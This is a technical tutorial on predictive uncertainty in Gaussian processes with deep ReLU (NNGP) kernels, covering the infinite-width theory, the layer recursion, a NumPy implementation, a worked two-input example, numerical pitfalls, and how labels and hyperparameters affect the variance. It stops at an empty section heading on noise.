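# Predictive uncertainty in Gaussian processes with deep ReLU kernels

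## Gaussian processes and the infinite-width limit of neural networks

Predictive uncertainty is a number that measures how far a model's prediction may be from the truth. Its main practical use is in deciding when to rely on a prediction, so that a system acts on predictions with low uncertainty and passes the rest to a person or a slower check. An ordinary neural network trained to predict a quantity does not provide this number, because training produces one set of weights, which gives one output for each input.

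A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Given a function's values at some points, linear algebra yields a prediction at any other point and the variance of that prediction. In the 1990s Radford Neal showed that a neural network with random weights becomes a GP as the width of its hidden layer goes to infinity, and later researchers extended the result to deep networks. In this limit, the predictive variance of a Bayesian neural network has an exact formula, while estimating it otherwise takes long simulation.

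Low predictive variance at an input may not be enough to justify a system acting on that input. The variance measures how tightly the training data constrain the function there, under a chosen prior. It does not reflect errors in that prior, and the network in use may differ from the one the variance formula describes.

### Regression with a Gaussian process

Formally, a GP is a family of random variables $f(x)$, one for each input $x$, such that the values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. If the mean is zero, as it is throughout what follows, a single function fixes the whole distribution. This is the kernel,

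$$k(x,x') = \mathbb{E}[f(x)f(x')],$$

the prior covariance between the outputs at two inputs. The value $k(x,x)$ is the prior variance at $x$. When $k(x,x')$ is large relative to the prior variances at the two inputs, an observation at $x'$ carries a lot of information about $f(x)$; when it is zero, the observation carries none.

Suppose the training set has $n$ inputs $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with targets $t_i = f(x_i) + \varepsilon_i$, where the errors $\varepsilon_i$ are independent Gaussians of variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Let $K$ be the $n \times n$ matrix of kernel values between training inputs, $k_*$ the vector of kernel values between a test input $x_*$ and each training input, and $I$ the identity matrix. Conditioning the joint Gaussian on the targets gives a Gaussian for $f(x_*)$ with mean and variance

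$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} t,$$

$$v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1} k_*.$$

*Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes* (Lee, Bahri and colleagues, 2017) uses these textbook formulas to make Bayesian predictions with infinitely wide deep networks. The mean is a weighted sum of the training targets. The variance is the prior variance at the test input minus the reduction due to the data. The inverse matrix accounts for redundancy, so if the noise is small, two nearly identical training inputs reduce the variance little more than one of them would.

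For example, suppose the prior variance is 1 everywhere, the noise variance is 0.1, and there is a single training example. The predictive variance at the training input is $1 - 1/1.1 \approx 0.09$. It rises to $1 - 0.81/1.1 \approx 0.26$ at an input whose prior correlation with the training input is 0.9, to 0.77 at correlation 0.5, and to 1, the prior variance, at correlation zero.

The targets $t$ do not appear in the formula for $v$, so with the kernel and the noise variance held fixed, replacing every training label with a wrong one would not change the variance. If one fits the kernel's parameters to the targets, the targets do affect the variance, but only through those few parameters. Low variance therefore means that the training inputs cover the neighbourhood of $x_*$, as defined by the kernel, but it is no evidence that the labels there were right.

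### Epistemic uncertainty and noise

Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty that more data could remove, unlike noise, which is scatter in the data themselves. The GP model separates the two. The underlying function, often called the latent function, has epistemic variance $v(x_*)$ at $x_*$, and a new measurement there has variance $v(x_*) + \sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

In the small case above, taking ten measurements at the same input instead of one reduces $v$ from 0.09 to about 0.01, and further measurements bring it closer to zero. The variance of a new measurement, which is $v$ plus the noise variance, never falls below 0.1. A gate that uses $v$ alone will therefore pass an input where the function is well determined but individual outcomes vary widely. When the noise is large, a gate that uses the sum can barely separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. From here on, predictive variance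 means $v$, without the noise.

Both formulas also take the kernel as given, so $v$ does not include uncertainty about whether functions drawn from the prior resemble the real one. This problem can arise in practice. In *Gaussian Process Behaviour in Wide Deep Neural Networks*, Matthews, Rowland and colleagues (2018) compared GPs with Bayesian networks and found that, with fixed parameters, both priors often fitted the larger datasets too badly for the results to be of practical interest. They switched to parameters fitted to the data.

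### Neal's argument for one hidden layer

The link to neural networks comes from a difficulty in treating them in a Bayesian way, which requires a prior over the weights even though a single weight has no direct meaning. Neal (1994) wrote in *Priors for Infinite Networks* that what matters is the prior over functions implied by the prior over weights. He worked out what this prior over functions becomes as the number of hidden units grows.

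Take a network with one hidden layer of $N$ units,

$$f(x) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j h_j(x), \qquad h_j(x) = \phi(a_j + u_j \cdot x),$$

where $\phi$ is the activation function, for example the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\phi(z) = \max(0,z)$. All weights and biases are independent Gaussians with mean zero. The output bias $b$ has variance $\sigma_b^2$ and each output weight $v_j$ has variance $\sigma_w^2/N$.

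For a fixed input $x$, the products $v_j h_j(x)$ are independent and identically distributed, because every hidden unit has its own incoming weights, all drawn from the same distribution. Each product has mean zero, because $v_j$ has mean zero and is independent of $h_j(x)$, and each has variance $(\sigma_w^2/N)\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]$. The sum of all $N$ products therefore has variance $\sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]$, which does not depend on $N$. If the weight variance were not divided by $N$, the output variance would grow in proportion to $N$ and there would be no limit. By the central limit theorem, the sum becomes Gaussian as $N \to \infty$, provided that $\mathbb{E}[h(x)^2]$ is finite. This condition holds even though ReLU outputs have no upper bound, because the square of a ReLU applied to a Gaussian variable has a finite mean.

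Now take several inputs at once. The same hidden units serve all of them, so $h_j(x)$ and $h_j(x')$ are dependent, and through this dependence an observation at one input becomes informative about another. For each unit, stack the products into a vector with one entry per input. The entries within a vector are dependent, but the vectors belonging to different units are still independent and identically distributed, so the multivariate central limit theorem applies. The outputs at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian, which is exactly the definition of a GP. Its kernel is

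$$k(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)h(x')],$$

with the expectation running over the incoming weights of a single unit. Williams, in *Computing with Infinite Networks*, derived this expectation in closed form for sigmoidal and Gaussian units.

With the hidden layer held fixed and only the output layer random, the network's output is a weighted sum of Gaussians, so it is exactly Gaussian at any width $N$, with covariance $\sigma_b^2 + (\sigma_w^2/N)\sum_j h_j(x)h_j(x')$. In a finite network this covariance is itself random, because it depends on which hidden units were drawn. As $N$ grows, the average over units converges to its expectation and the network approaches a GP. A finite random network differs from a GP because its covariance still fluctuates. *Entropic bounds for conditionally Gaussian vectors and applications to neural networks* (Celli and Peccati, 2025) uses this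 observation to bound the distance between the two.

The Gaussian limit depends on the weights having bounded variance and being independent. *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) attributes the limit to bounded variance and studies weights with unbounded variance. In *Posterior Bayesian Neural Networks with Dependent Weights* (2025), the covariance matrix remains random even at infinite width, and the limiting posterior is a mixture of Gaussians, so the simple formula for $v$ does not apply.

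### More than one hidden layer

If the first hidden layer is infinitely wide, the inputs to the second layer's activation functions are independent draws from a GP, and Neal's argument also applies to the second layer. Lee and colleagues extend this to deeper networks by induction, taking the layer widths to infinity one at a time, starting with the first. Each layer's kernel is a fixed function of the previous layer's kernel, and this function has a closed form for ReLU. The resulting GP is called the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP), and its kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the weight and bias variances.

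The induction takes layers to infinite width one at a time, and Matthews and colleagues explain why it alone does not settle the case where all the widths grow together. At any finite width, the first layer's outputs are only approximately Gaussian, and the second layer's units are not independent, because they all depend on the same first-layer units. The speed at which one layer approaches its limit could affect the distribution in the next. Matthews and colleagues rule this out using exchangeability, a weaker property than independence. The units in a layer are exchangeable because their joint distribution stays the same under any relabelling, and a version of the central limit theorem holds for such variables.

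Their theorem covers any fixed number of hidden layers and allows the widths to grow at different rates, as long as they all increase. It requires independent Gaussian weights whose variances scale inversely with width, and a continuous activation function that satisfies $|\phi(u)| \le c + m|u|$ for some constants $c$ and $m$. ReLU satisfies this with $c = 0$ and $m = 1$, but an exponential activation does not. The theorem applies to a countable set of inputs, so it does not cover properties such as continuity. Bracale, Favaro and colleagues (2021), in *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks*, proved convergence to the GP as a continuous random function over the whole input space, under suitable conditions on the activation.

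The limit assumes that depth stays fixed as the widths grow. Matthews and colleagues drew 2,000 random ReLU networks, evaluated them at ten random inputs, and measured the distance between the resulting distribution and 2,000 samples from the corresponding GP. At every depth the distance shrank as the networks widened, but at equal width the deeper networks were further from their GP, so a width that is ample for two layers may be too small for ten. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) gives explicit bounds that, under further assumptions, also allow the depth to go to infinity along with the widths.

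For fixed depth and a fixed finite set of inputs, Celli and Peccati show that the distance between the network's output distribution and the Gaussian limit falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the width, and that no faster rate is possible in general. One of the distances they use is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. The result requires the kernel matrix at every layer to be invertible. If the bias variance is positive, this holds whenever the inputs are all distinct. If the bias variance is zero, no two inputs may be proportional to each other. For example, doubling the input of a bias-free ReLU network doubles its output, so the first output determines the second.

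The constant in front of $1/N$ depends on the inputs, though, and a training set can be large. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) tracks this dependence in an earlier bound for networks with one hidden layer. For polynomial activations, the total error over $n$ inputs is at most of order $\sqrt{n/N}$, so the bound is informative only if the width grows at least as fast as the number of inputs. The error per input does not grow with $n$. This does not prove that a network of width 1,000 with 50,000 training images is far from its limit, because ReLU is not a polynomial and an upper bound can be loose. But wide layers alone are weak evidence that a network is near its limit, and width should also be judged against the size of the dataset.

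### From the prior to the posterior

The results so far describe random networks before any data are observed, but the predictive variance comes from the posterior. For a long time, the evidence that wide Bayesian networks have the GP's posterior was empirical. Hron, Bahri and colleagues (2020) gave a short proof in *Exact posterior distributions of wide Bayesian neural networks*. The posterior is the prior reweighted by the likelihood of the training targets and divided by a normalising constant. This reweighting preserves convergence if the likelihood depends on the network only through its outputs at the training inputs and is a bounded, continuous function of them. Under that condition, whenever the priors converge to the GP, the exact posteriors converge to the GP's posterior. Gaussian noise and the usual softmax likelihood for classification both meet the condition, although with softmax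 the limiting posterior is no longer Gaussian.

This convergence is weak, meaning that it concerns the averages of bounded functions. The mean and variance are averages of unbounded functions, so their convergence also requires the corresponding averages to converge under the prior. This condition is technical, but it matters here because the variance is the quantity of interest, and a reader who checks only the main proposition would miss it.

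Hron and colleagues also tested the result using exact posterior samples, which they obtained by drawing weights from the prior and keeping each draw with a probability equal to its likelihood. For a network with three hidden layers on a small one-dimensional dataset, they kept 8,596 of two million draws at width 1,000. As the width rose from 1 to 1,000, the mean and variance of the samples converged to the NNGP values.

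The same experiment shows roughly how loose the theoretical guarantee is. Celli and Peccati also bound the error in the posterior by a constant times $1/N$, but that constant includes roughly the square of the ratio between the highest possible likelihood and the average likelihood under the prior. In the sampling scheme of Hron and colleagues, this ratio is the number of draws per accepted sample, about 233, so the squared factor alone is about 54,000. More training data or less noise would normally increase it. The measured agreement at width 1,000 is far better than the bound guarantees, so in practice one has to measure the agreement directly.

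Matthews and colleagues compared Bayesian neural networks with the corresponding GP on six small datasets, using Monte Carlo sampling for networks with three hidden layers of 50 ReLU units. The network and the GP agreed closely on five datasets. On the sixth, which concerned yacht hydrodynamics, the finite network predicted better than the GP. This dataset had the most input dimensions of those with 100 training points. One of the Monte Carlo runs took 44 hours on ten processor cores, while the GP took seconds.

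All of this concerns exact Bayesian inference. Practitioners often approximate the posterior by treating every weight as independent (mean-field variational inference), which can lead to a quite different limit. Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) proved in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data* that with Gaussian noise and an odd activation function, such as tanh, the best approximation of this kind reverts to the prior as the width grows. ReLU is not odd, and they show that the result does not hold for every activation function. Still, a mismatch between an NNGP variance and the output of an approximate Bayesian network may come from the approximation.

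In the infinite-width limit, the outputs of a network with several outputs are independent under the prior and, with Gaussian noise, under the posterior too. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) calls this an absurdly stubborn set of beliefs. In a ten-class problem treated as regression on the labels, with the same noise variance for each output, all ten outputs have the same predictive variance at a given input, since $v$ does not depend on the targets. The variance can therefore show that an image is unfamiliar, but not which classes the model might confuse.

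### Bayesian networks, trained networks and a single network

People use "the uncertainty of a wide neural network" to mean different quantities. The NNGP posterior comes from Bayesian inference, without gradient descent. It weights all random networks by how well they fit the data, and its uncertainty at $x_*$ is the spread of their weighted outputs. At infinite width, the formula for $v$ with the NNGP kernel gives this spread exactly.

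Most networks come from gradient descent, however. One can draw random starting weights, train, and repeat the whole procedure with new random starts, which also produces a distribution over functions. The kernel that governs this training is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), the inner product of the gradients of the output with respect to all parameters $\theta$,

$$\Theta(x,x') = \nabla_\theta f(x) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

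It measures how much a small gradient step that changes the output at $x'$ also changes the output at $x$. In a finite network it varies with the random start and drifts during training. In the infinite-width limit it becomes a fixed function, provided that the factor $\sigma_w/\sqrt{N}$ sits in the network's equations and the weights themselves start with variance 1. The network then trains like a linear model. For squared error and training to convergence, with an invertible NTK matrix $\Theta$ on the training inputs $X$ and $\Theta_*$ as the vector of NTK values between $x_*$ and those inputs, the trained output is

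$$f_\infty(x_*) = f_0(x_*) + \Theta_*^\top \Theta^{-1}\,(t - f_0(X)),$$

where $f_0$ is the network at its random start. The trained network is the starting network plus a correction that makes it fit the targets. Since $f_0$ is a draw from the NNGP and the correction is linear in it, $f_\infty$ is Gaussian too, but its variance across random starts involves both kernels and generally differs from $v$. In the plots of Hron and colleagues the predictions of the NNGP and the NTK are visibly different on the same data. *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes* (2025) bounds the distance between a trained finite network with one hidden layer and its associated GP at any positive training time. An ensemble of networks trained from different seeds samples this second distribution, so its spread is no direct check on the NNGP variance.

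A single deployed network is one draw from that distribution and has no variance of its own. No theorem described above implies that its error at $x_*$ is small when the NNGP variance there is small. The evidence for such a link is empirical. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), Lee and colleagues observed that the accuracy of networks trained by gradient descent approached that of the NNGP as the networks widened, and that the GP's uncertainty correlated strongly with the trained networks' prediction errors. A gate that uses the NNGP variance to screen a finite trained network's predictions depends on that correlation holding for its own data.

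## Computing the ReLU kernel and its predictive variance

The predictive variance for a deep ReLU network depends on its kernel, which is computed recursively, one hidden layer at a time. The only difficult part of each step is finding the expected product of two ReLUs applied to correlated Gaussian variables.

### The expected product of two ReLUs

Take one hidden unit and two inputs $x$ and $x'$. In the infinite-width limit, the values $z$ and $z'$ that reach the unit's activation function are jointly Gaussian with mean zero. Call their variances $q$ and $q'$ and their correlation $c$, and write $c = \cos\theta$ with $\theta$ between 0 and $\pi$. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are independent standard Gaussians, the pair

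$$z = \sqrt{q}\,g_1, \qquad z' = \sqrt{q'}\,(g_1\cos\theta + g_2\sin\theta)$$

has these variances and this correlation.

Multiplying the argument of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so $\sqrt{q}$ and $\sqrt{q'}$ come out of the expectation as factors. The rest depends on $\theta$ alone. In polar coordinates, $g_1 = r\cos\alpha$ and $g_2 = r\sin\alpha$, and the second bracket becomes $r\cos(\alpha-\theta)$. Both ReLUs are nonzero only where both cosines are positive, which is the wedge from $\alpha = \theta - \pi/2$ to $\alpha = \pi/2$. Therefore

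$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')] = \frac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\int_0^\infty r^3 e^{-r^2/2}\,dr \int_{\theta-\pi/2}^{\pi/2}\cos\alpha\,\cos(\alpha-\theta)\,d\alpha.$$

The first integral equals 2. For the second, replace the product of cosines by $\tfrac12[\cos\theta + \cos(2\alpha-\theta)]$ and integrate, which gives $\tfrac12[\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta]$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(z)\phi(z')] = \frac{\sqrt{qq'}}{2\pi}\,\big[\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big].$$

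Cho and Saul first derived this closed form in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (2009). Their longer derivation also covers step functions and higher powers of the ReLU, and they called the whole family arc-cosine kernels. Their definition includes an extra factor of 2, which makes the order-one kernel of an input with itself equal to the input's squared length. The ReLU expectation is therefore half of their order-one kernel, as *Neighborhood Sampling Does Not Learn the Same Graph Neural Network* (2025) states. Overlooking this factor in code doubles the weight variance at every hidden layer without raising an error. With zero bias variance and ten hidden layers, the prior variance comes out about 1,000 times too large.

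### The layer recursion

Let $d$ be the number of input dimensions. Before any ReLU, the first layer of weights gives the input-layer kernel

$$k^0(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{x\cdot x'}{d},$$

and each hidden layer $l = 1,\dots,L$ then turns $k^{l-1}$ into $k^l$. Write $\rho$ for the geometric mean of the two variances before the layer, and $\theta$ for the angle whose cosine is the correlation before it:

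$$\rho = \sqrt{k^{l-1}(x,x)\,k^{l-1}(x',x')}, \qquad \theta = \arccos\frac{k^{l-1}(x,x')}{\rho}.$$

Inserting the expected product of two ReLUs gives

$$k^l(x,x') = \sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2\,\frac{\rho}{2\pi}\,\big[\sin\theta + (\pi-\theta)\cos\theta\big].$$

The kernel of the network's output is $k^L$. When $L = 0$, there is no ReLU and the model is Bayesian linear regression. Lee and colleagues give an equivalent recursion. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2018) use it unchanged in *Robustness Guarantees for Bayesian Inference with Gaussian Processes* to analyse the safety of digit classifiers.

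Cho and Saul justified the deep version differently, by applying the feature map behind their kernel to its own output. Matthews and colleagues object that this is a type error, since the feature map takes a $d$-dimensional input but its output may have infinitely many dimensions. The formula is still valid because it solves the covariance recursion of a deep random network, and Matthews and colleagues used it in all their experiments.

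The recursion splits into a part for size and a part for angle. The size of the signal at an input is its variance $q_l(x) = k^l(x,x)$. Setting $\theta = 0$ in the recursion gives

$$q_l(x) = \sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\,q_{l-1}(x).$$

The factor of one half appears because a ReLU sets the negative half of a symmetric distribution to zero, which halves its mean square. With $\sigma_w^2 = 2$ and $\sigma_b^2 = 0$, the size is the same at every layer.

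The angular part is the correlation map

$$f(c) = \frac{\sqrt{1-c^2} + (\pi - \arccos c)\,c}{\pi}.$$

If the bias variance is zero, a hidden layer changes the correlation between two inputs from $c$ to $f(c)$, whatever the weight variance. If the bias variance is positive and both inputs have the same size $q$, the new correlation is a weighted average of 1 and $f(c)$, with weights proportional to $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_w^2 q/2$. Because both inputs share the bias, it moves their correlation closer to 1.

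The map has $f(-1) = 0$, $f(0) = 1/\pi \approx 0.318$ and $f(1) = 1$. Opposite inputs end up with a correlation of 0 because a unit without a bias is never active for both $x$ and $-x$, while orthogonal inputs become positively correlated. The correlation between inputs that are already close barely changes, since the slope of $f$ at $c = 1$ is 1. For example, a correlation of 0.99 rises only to 0.9903. Below 1, $f(c)$ always exceeds $c$, so repeated application pushes every correlation towards 1.

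With the right weight variance, the order-one kernel preserves the inputs' magnitude, which may matter in deep kernels. In image classification experiments with up to six levels, Cho and Saul found that their multilayer kernels performed well only when every level above the first used the order-one kernel. They suspect that the other orders lose or distort information about the inputs' magnitude.

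### The procedure and its cost

For $n$ training inputs and $m$ test inputs, the computation runs as follows.

1. Scale every training and test input to the same length. The ReLU formula does not require this, but it gives all inputs the same prior variance, so that only correlations vary.
2. Compute $k^0$ for all pairs of training inputs, for all training-test pairs, and for each test input with itself. This takes about $(n^2 + nm)\,d$ multiplications.
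3. Apply the recursion $L$ times to all of these values, at a cost proportional to $L(n^2 + nm)$.
4. Add the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ to the diagonal of the training matrix $K$, and nowhere else.
5. Find the Cholesky factor of the result, the lower triangular matrix $R$ with $RR^\top = K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I$. This takes about $n^3/6$ operations.
6. For the mean, solve $RR^\top a = t$ by two triangular solves, once per set of targets. The prediction at $x_*$ is $k_*^\top a$.
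7. For the variance, solve $Rs = k_*$ for each test input, at about $n^2/2$ operations, and compute $v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - s^\top s$.

Steps 5 to 7 and their operation counts follow *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*. Rasmussen and Williams prefer the Cholesky factor to a direct matrix inverse because it is faster and numerically more stable. For classification, Lee and colleagues set the target to 0.9 for the correct class and −0.1 for every other class. All classes share one Cholesky factor.

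With zero bias variance, the one-layer kernel is the product of the two inputs' lengths and a function of the angle between them. *Deep Neural Networks as Point Estimates for Deep Gaussian Processes* (2021) shows that the functions belonging to this kernel, which include every posterior mean, have the form $\|x\|\,g(x/\|x\|)$. The prior variance then grows with the square of an input's length. The drawback of scaling is that the variance no longer depends on length at all.

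Lee and colleagues needed 90 to 140 seconds per layer to build the training matrix for all 50,000 MNIST training images on 64 processors. Solving the linear equations for 1,000 test images took another 180 to 220 seconds. A matrix of that size takes up 20 gigabytes in double precision. Doubling the training set multiplies the computation needed for factorisation by eight, though approximations exist for larger sets.

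The amount of computation per prediction matters more for a system that has to screen inputs as they arrive. Once $a$ and the kernel values are known, the mean at a new input takes $n$ multiplications, while the variance takes about $n^2/2$. With 50,000 training images, that is 50,000 multiplications for the mean and 1.25 billion for the variance, so computing the variance accounts for nearly all the arithmetic in a variance gate.

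In Python, with the NumPy library as `np`, the kernel needs only a few lines:

```python
def relu_kernel(A, B, L, sw2, sb2):
    _, d = A.shape
    K = sb2 + sw2 * A @ B.T / d
    qa = sb2 + sw2 * (A * A).sum(axis=1) / d
    qb = sb2 + sw2 * (B * B).sum(axis=1) / d
    for _ in range(L):
        size = np.sqrt(np.outer(qa, qb))
        c = np.clip(K / size, -1, 1)
        f = (np.sqrt(1 - c * c) + (np.pi - np.arccos(c)) * c) / np.pi
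        K = sb2 + sw2 / 2 * size * f
        qa = sb2 + sw2 / 2 * qa
        qb = sb2 + sw2 / 2 * qb
    return K, qa, qb
```

The rows of `A` and `B` are inputs. The function returns the kernel matrix between the two sets and the prior variances of each.

The most direct ready-made option is Google's library Neural Tangents. A user assembles a network from standard parts, and the library returns the kernel of the corresponding GP, as PyPI's *Fast and Easy Infinite Neural Networks in Python* describes. The library's documentation, Google's *Neural Tangents* (2021), lists a module for predictions with the NNGP and the NTK and a function that estimates kernels by sampling random finite networks, which is a useful independent check on handwritten code. The repository is archived and was last changed in March 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Fast and Easy Infinite Neural Networks in Python*.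 General GP packages can also handle steps 4 to 7. Dive into Deep Learning's *Gaussian Process Inference* uses one of them, GPyTorch, to which a user can add the recursion as a custom kernel.

### An example with two training inputs

You can test any implementation on the following example, which is small enough to work out with a pocket calculator. The inputs are unit vectors in the plane ($d = 2$), with $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, $\sigma_b^2 = 0$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 = 0$. The input-layer kernel is therefore the cosine of the angle between two inputs, and every input has prior variance 1 at every depth. The training inputs lie at 0° and 90°, and the test input lies at 45°.

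Let $r$ be the correlation between the two training inputs and $a$ the correlation between the test input and either of them. For a two-by-two matrix the variance formula reduces to

$$v = 1 - \frac{2a^2}{1+r}.$$

At $L = 0$ the correlations are $r = \cos 90° = 0$ and $a = \cos 45° \approx 0.707$, so $v = 1 - 2 \times 0.5 = 0$. Applying the map once gives $r = f(0) \approx 0.318$ and $a = f(0.707) \approx 0.755$, so $v \approx 1 - 1.141/1.318 \approx 0.134$. Applying it again gives the last row of the table. For comparison, the final column shows the variance $1 - a^2$ when the only training input is the one at 0°.

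| Hidden layers L | Training–training correlation r | Test–training correlation a | Variance, both training inputs | Variance, one training input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.707 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.318 | 0.755 | 0.134 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.494 | 0.792 | 0.160 | 0.372 |

The zero in the first row is correct. Without a hidden layer or a bias, the model is a linear function of two coordinates with two unknown weights. Two noise-free observations in different directions determine both weights, so the variance is zero everywhere in the plane, however far from the data. The value at 45° is the sum of the two observed values divided by $\sqrt2$. One hidden layer of ReLUs makes the function flexible between the two directions, so some uncertainty remains.

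Suppose the true function equals 1 at every angle, so both training targets are 1. At 45°, the linear model predicts 1.414 with zero variance, even though its error is 0.41. The model with one hidden layer predicts 1.146 with a standard deviation of 0.37, so its error of about 0.15 is well within one standard deviation.

Between $L = 1$ and $L = 2$, the variance rises even though the test input becomes more correlated with each training input. This happens because the two training inputs also become more correlated with each other, so the second adds less information. With a single training input there is no such redundancy, and the variance falls with each layer. Similarity to the nearest training input is therefore a poor substitute for the full variance formula.

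### Numerical faults and their signs

The most common fault is a failed Cholesky factorisation, which needs a strictly positive definite matrix. *Stable and Efficient Gaussian Process Calculations* notes that a valid kernel guarantees only that the matrix $K$ is positive semidefinite. $K$ can therefore be singular, as it is when the training inputs contain duplicates. Scaling inputs to the same length can create duplicates, because two images that differ only by a constant brightness factor become identical. In the example, any third training input makes the linear kernel's matrix singular, because a model with two weights cannot give three points in the plane independent values.

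The usual remedy is to add a small amount to the diagonal. Lee and colleagues started with a noise variance of $10^{-10}$ and multiplied it by ten each time the factorisation failed. This fixes the numerical problem but also changes the model. The variance at a training input cannot exceed the noise variance, and if the prior variance is 1 and the loop stops at $10^{-3}$, differences between variances below about that size mostly reflect the added noise. An automatic loop should log its final value.

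Rounding can also make the computed variance slightly negative where the data nearly determine the function, because the two terms in the variance formula are then almost equal. In the example at $L = 0$, if both covariances are stored as the double-precision number closest to $1/\sqrt2$, the sum of their squares comes out slightly above 1, and the computed variance is $-2.2 \times 10^{-16}$ instead of zero. Setting such a value to zero is harmless. A nearly singular matrix enlarges rounding errors, so if the negative values are larger but still small, more noise should be added to the diagonal before any remaining ones are set to zero.

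A large negative variance points to a programming error, usually an inconsistency between the three sets of kernel values. The example with $L = 1$ gives $-2.46$ if the test input is unscaled, and so twice as long as it should be, but its prior variance is still set to 1. Some inconsistencies give wrong but plausible variances. For example, combining the training matrix for one hidden layer with the test covariances for two gives 0.048. Only a comparison with known values, such as those in the table, reveals these errors.

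Rounding can also push a computed correlation slightly above 1, where the arc cosine is undefined, and the resulting not-a-number value spreads through the whole factorisation. The clipping step in the code prevents this. Lee and colleagues, who computed their kernels by numerical integration, kept a separate lookup table for correlations of exactly 1.

In single precision, the computed correlation between two inputs less than about 0.014° apart is exactly 1, so the model treats them as identical. JAX, the numerical library that Neural Tangents is built on, uses single precision unless the user enables 64-bit mode. Depth makes the problem worse by pushing all correlations towards 1. Lee and colleagues found that at large depths the remaining differences became too small to represent numerically, and test accuracy fell to chance.

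### Labels and the variance

The targets $t$ enter the procedure only in step 6, so they cannot affect the variance when the parameters are fixed. *Regression* attributes this to the Gaussian distribution, since when one conditions a joint Gaussian on some of its variables, their observed values change the mean of the others but not the covariance.

In the example with one hidden layer, the mean at 45° is $0.573\,(t_1 + t_2)$. Targets of 1 and 1 give a prediction of 1.146, and targets of 1 and −1 give 0. The variance is 0.134 in both cases, even though the second pair of targets implies a function that changes much faster between the two inputs. Adding a third training example at 45° reduces the variance there to zero, even if its label is mistyped as 1,000.

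Fitted parameters are the one route by which labels reach the variance. The standard criterion for fitting them is the log marginal likelihood, the log probability of the observed targets under the prior,

$$\log p(t) = -\tfrac12\,t^\top(K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}t - \tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I| - \tfrac n2\log 2\pi.$$

Only the first term contains the labels. To see how much they can do, take the noise-free case and fit a single parameter, a factor $\lambda$ that multiplies the whole kernel. Replacing $K$ by $\lambda K$ and setting the derivative with respect to $\lambda$ to zero gives

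$$\lambda = \frac{t^\top K^{-1} t}{n},$$

and every predictive variance becomes $\lambda$ times its old value. With one hidden layer, targets of 1 and 1 give $\lambda \approx 0.76$ and a variance of 0.10 at 45°. Targets of 1 and −1 give $\lambda \approx 1.47$ and a variance of 0.20.

So the surprising labels raise the variance by the same factor at every input, and a gate that rejects the most uncertain 5% of inputs still rejects the same ones. Fitting the noise variance or the bias variance as well can change the ranking of inputs by uncertainty, but each is a single number for the whole dataset, so neither can raise the variance only in the region where the labels are wrong.

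This limits which errors a safety gate can catch. If annotators consistently confuse two classes, or an attacker inserts mislabelled training examples, the training inputs cover the affected region as densely as they would with correct labels. The mean there is wrong but the variance is low, so the gate passes the error. Collecting more data from the same faulty source lowers the variance further.

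One way to find bad labels is to predict each training target from all the others and compare the prediction with the recorded label. The prediction for target $i$ has mean $t_i - (At)_i/A_{ii}$ and variance $1/A_{ii}$, including noise, where $A = (K + \sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}$. The Cholesky factor already provides $A$, so the test takes little computation and no refitting. A label many standard deviations from its prediction is worth checking. The test works for isolated mistakes, but when a cluster of similar inputs has the same wrong label, each prediction relies on other wrong labels and the residuals stay small.

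## Setting the weight variance, bias variance and noise

A Gaussian process with a deep ReLU kernel has three hyperparameters besides depth: the weight variance $\sigma_w^2$, the bias variance $\sigma_b^2$ and the noise variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$. Some changes to them alter the predictive variance by a factor of thousands without changing any prediction, so accurate predictions are not evidence that the variance is the right size.

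### The weight variance as a scale factor

If the bias variance is zero, every hidden layer multiplies the size of the signal by $\sigma_w^2/2$, and the input layer multiplies it by $\sigma_w^2$. Let $c_L$ be the correlation between two inputs after $L$ applications of the correlation map. The kernel is then

$$k^L(x,x') = \sigma_w^2\left(\frac{\sigma_w^2}{2}\right)^{L}\frac{\|x\|\,\|x'\|}{d}\;c_L .$$

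The weight variance appears only in the factor at the front. Over ten hidden layers, $(\sigma_w^2/2)^L$ is about 107 for a weight variance of 3.19 and about 0.11 for 1.6. With the input layer included, the two prior variances differ by a factor of nearly 2,000. The larger value comes from Lee and colleagues, who found that 3.19 with no bias was the best starting weight variance for finite networks trained on 1,000 MNIST digits.

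Without noise, multiplying the kernel by $\lambda$ leaves the mean, $k_*^\top K^{-1}t$, unchanged because the factor cancels, but it multiplies every variance by $\lambda$, as the previous section showed. A gate that rejects a fixed share of the inputs therefore rejects the same ones at 3.19 and at 1.6, while a gate with a fixed threshold, such as 0.5, might reject nearly everything at one setting and nothing at the other.

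### Noise and the signal-to-noise ratio

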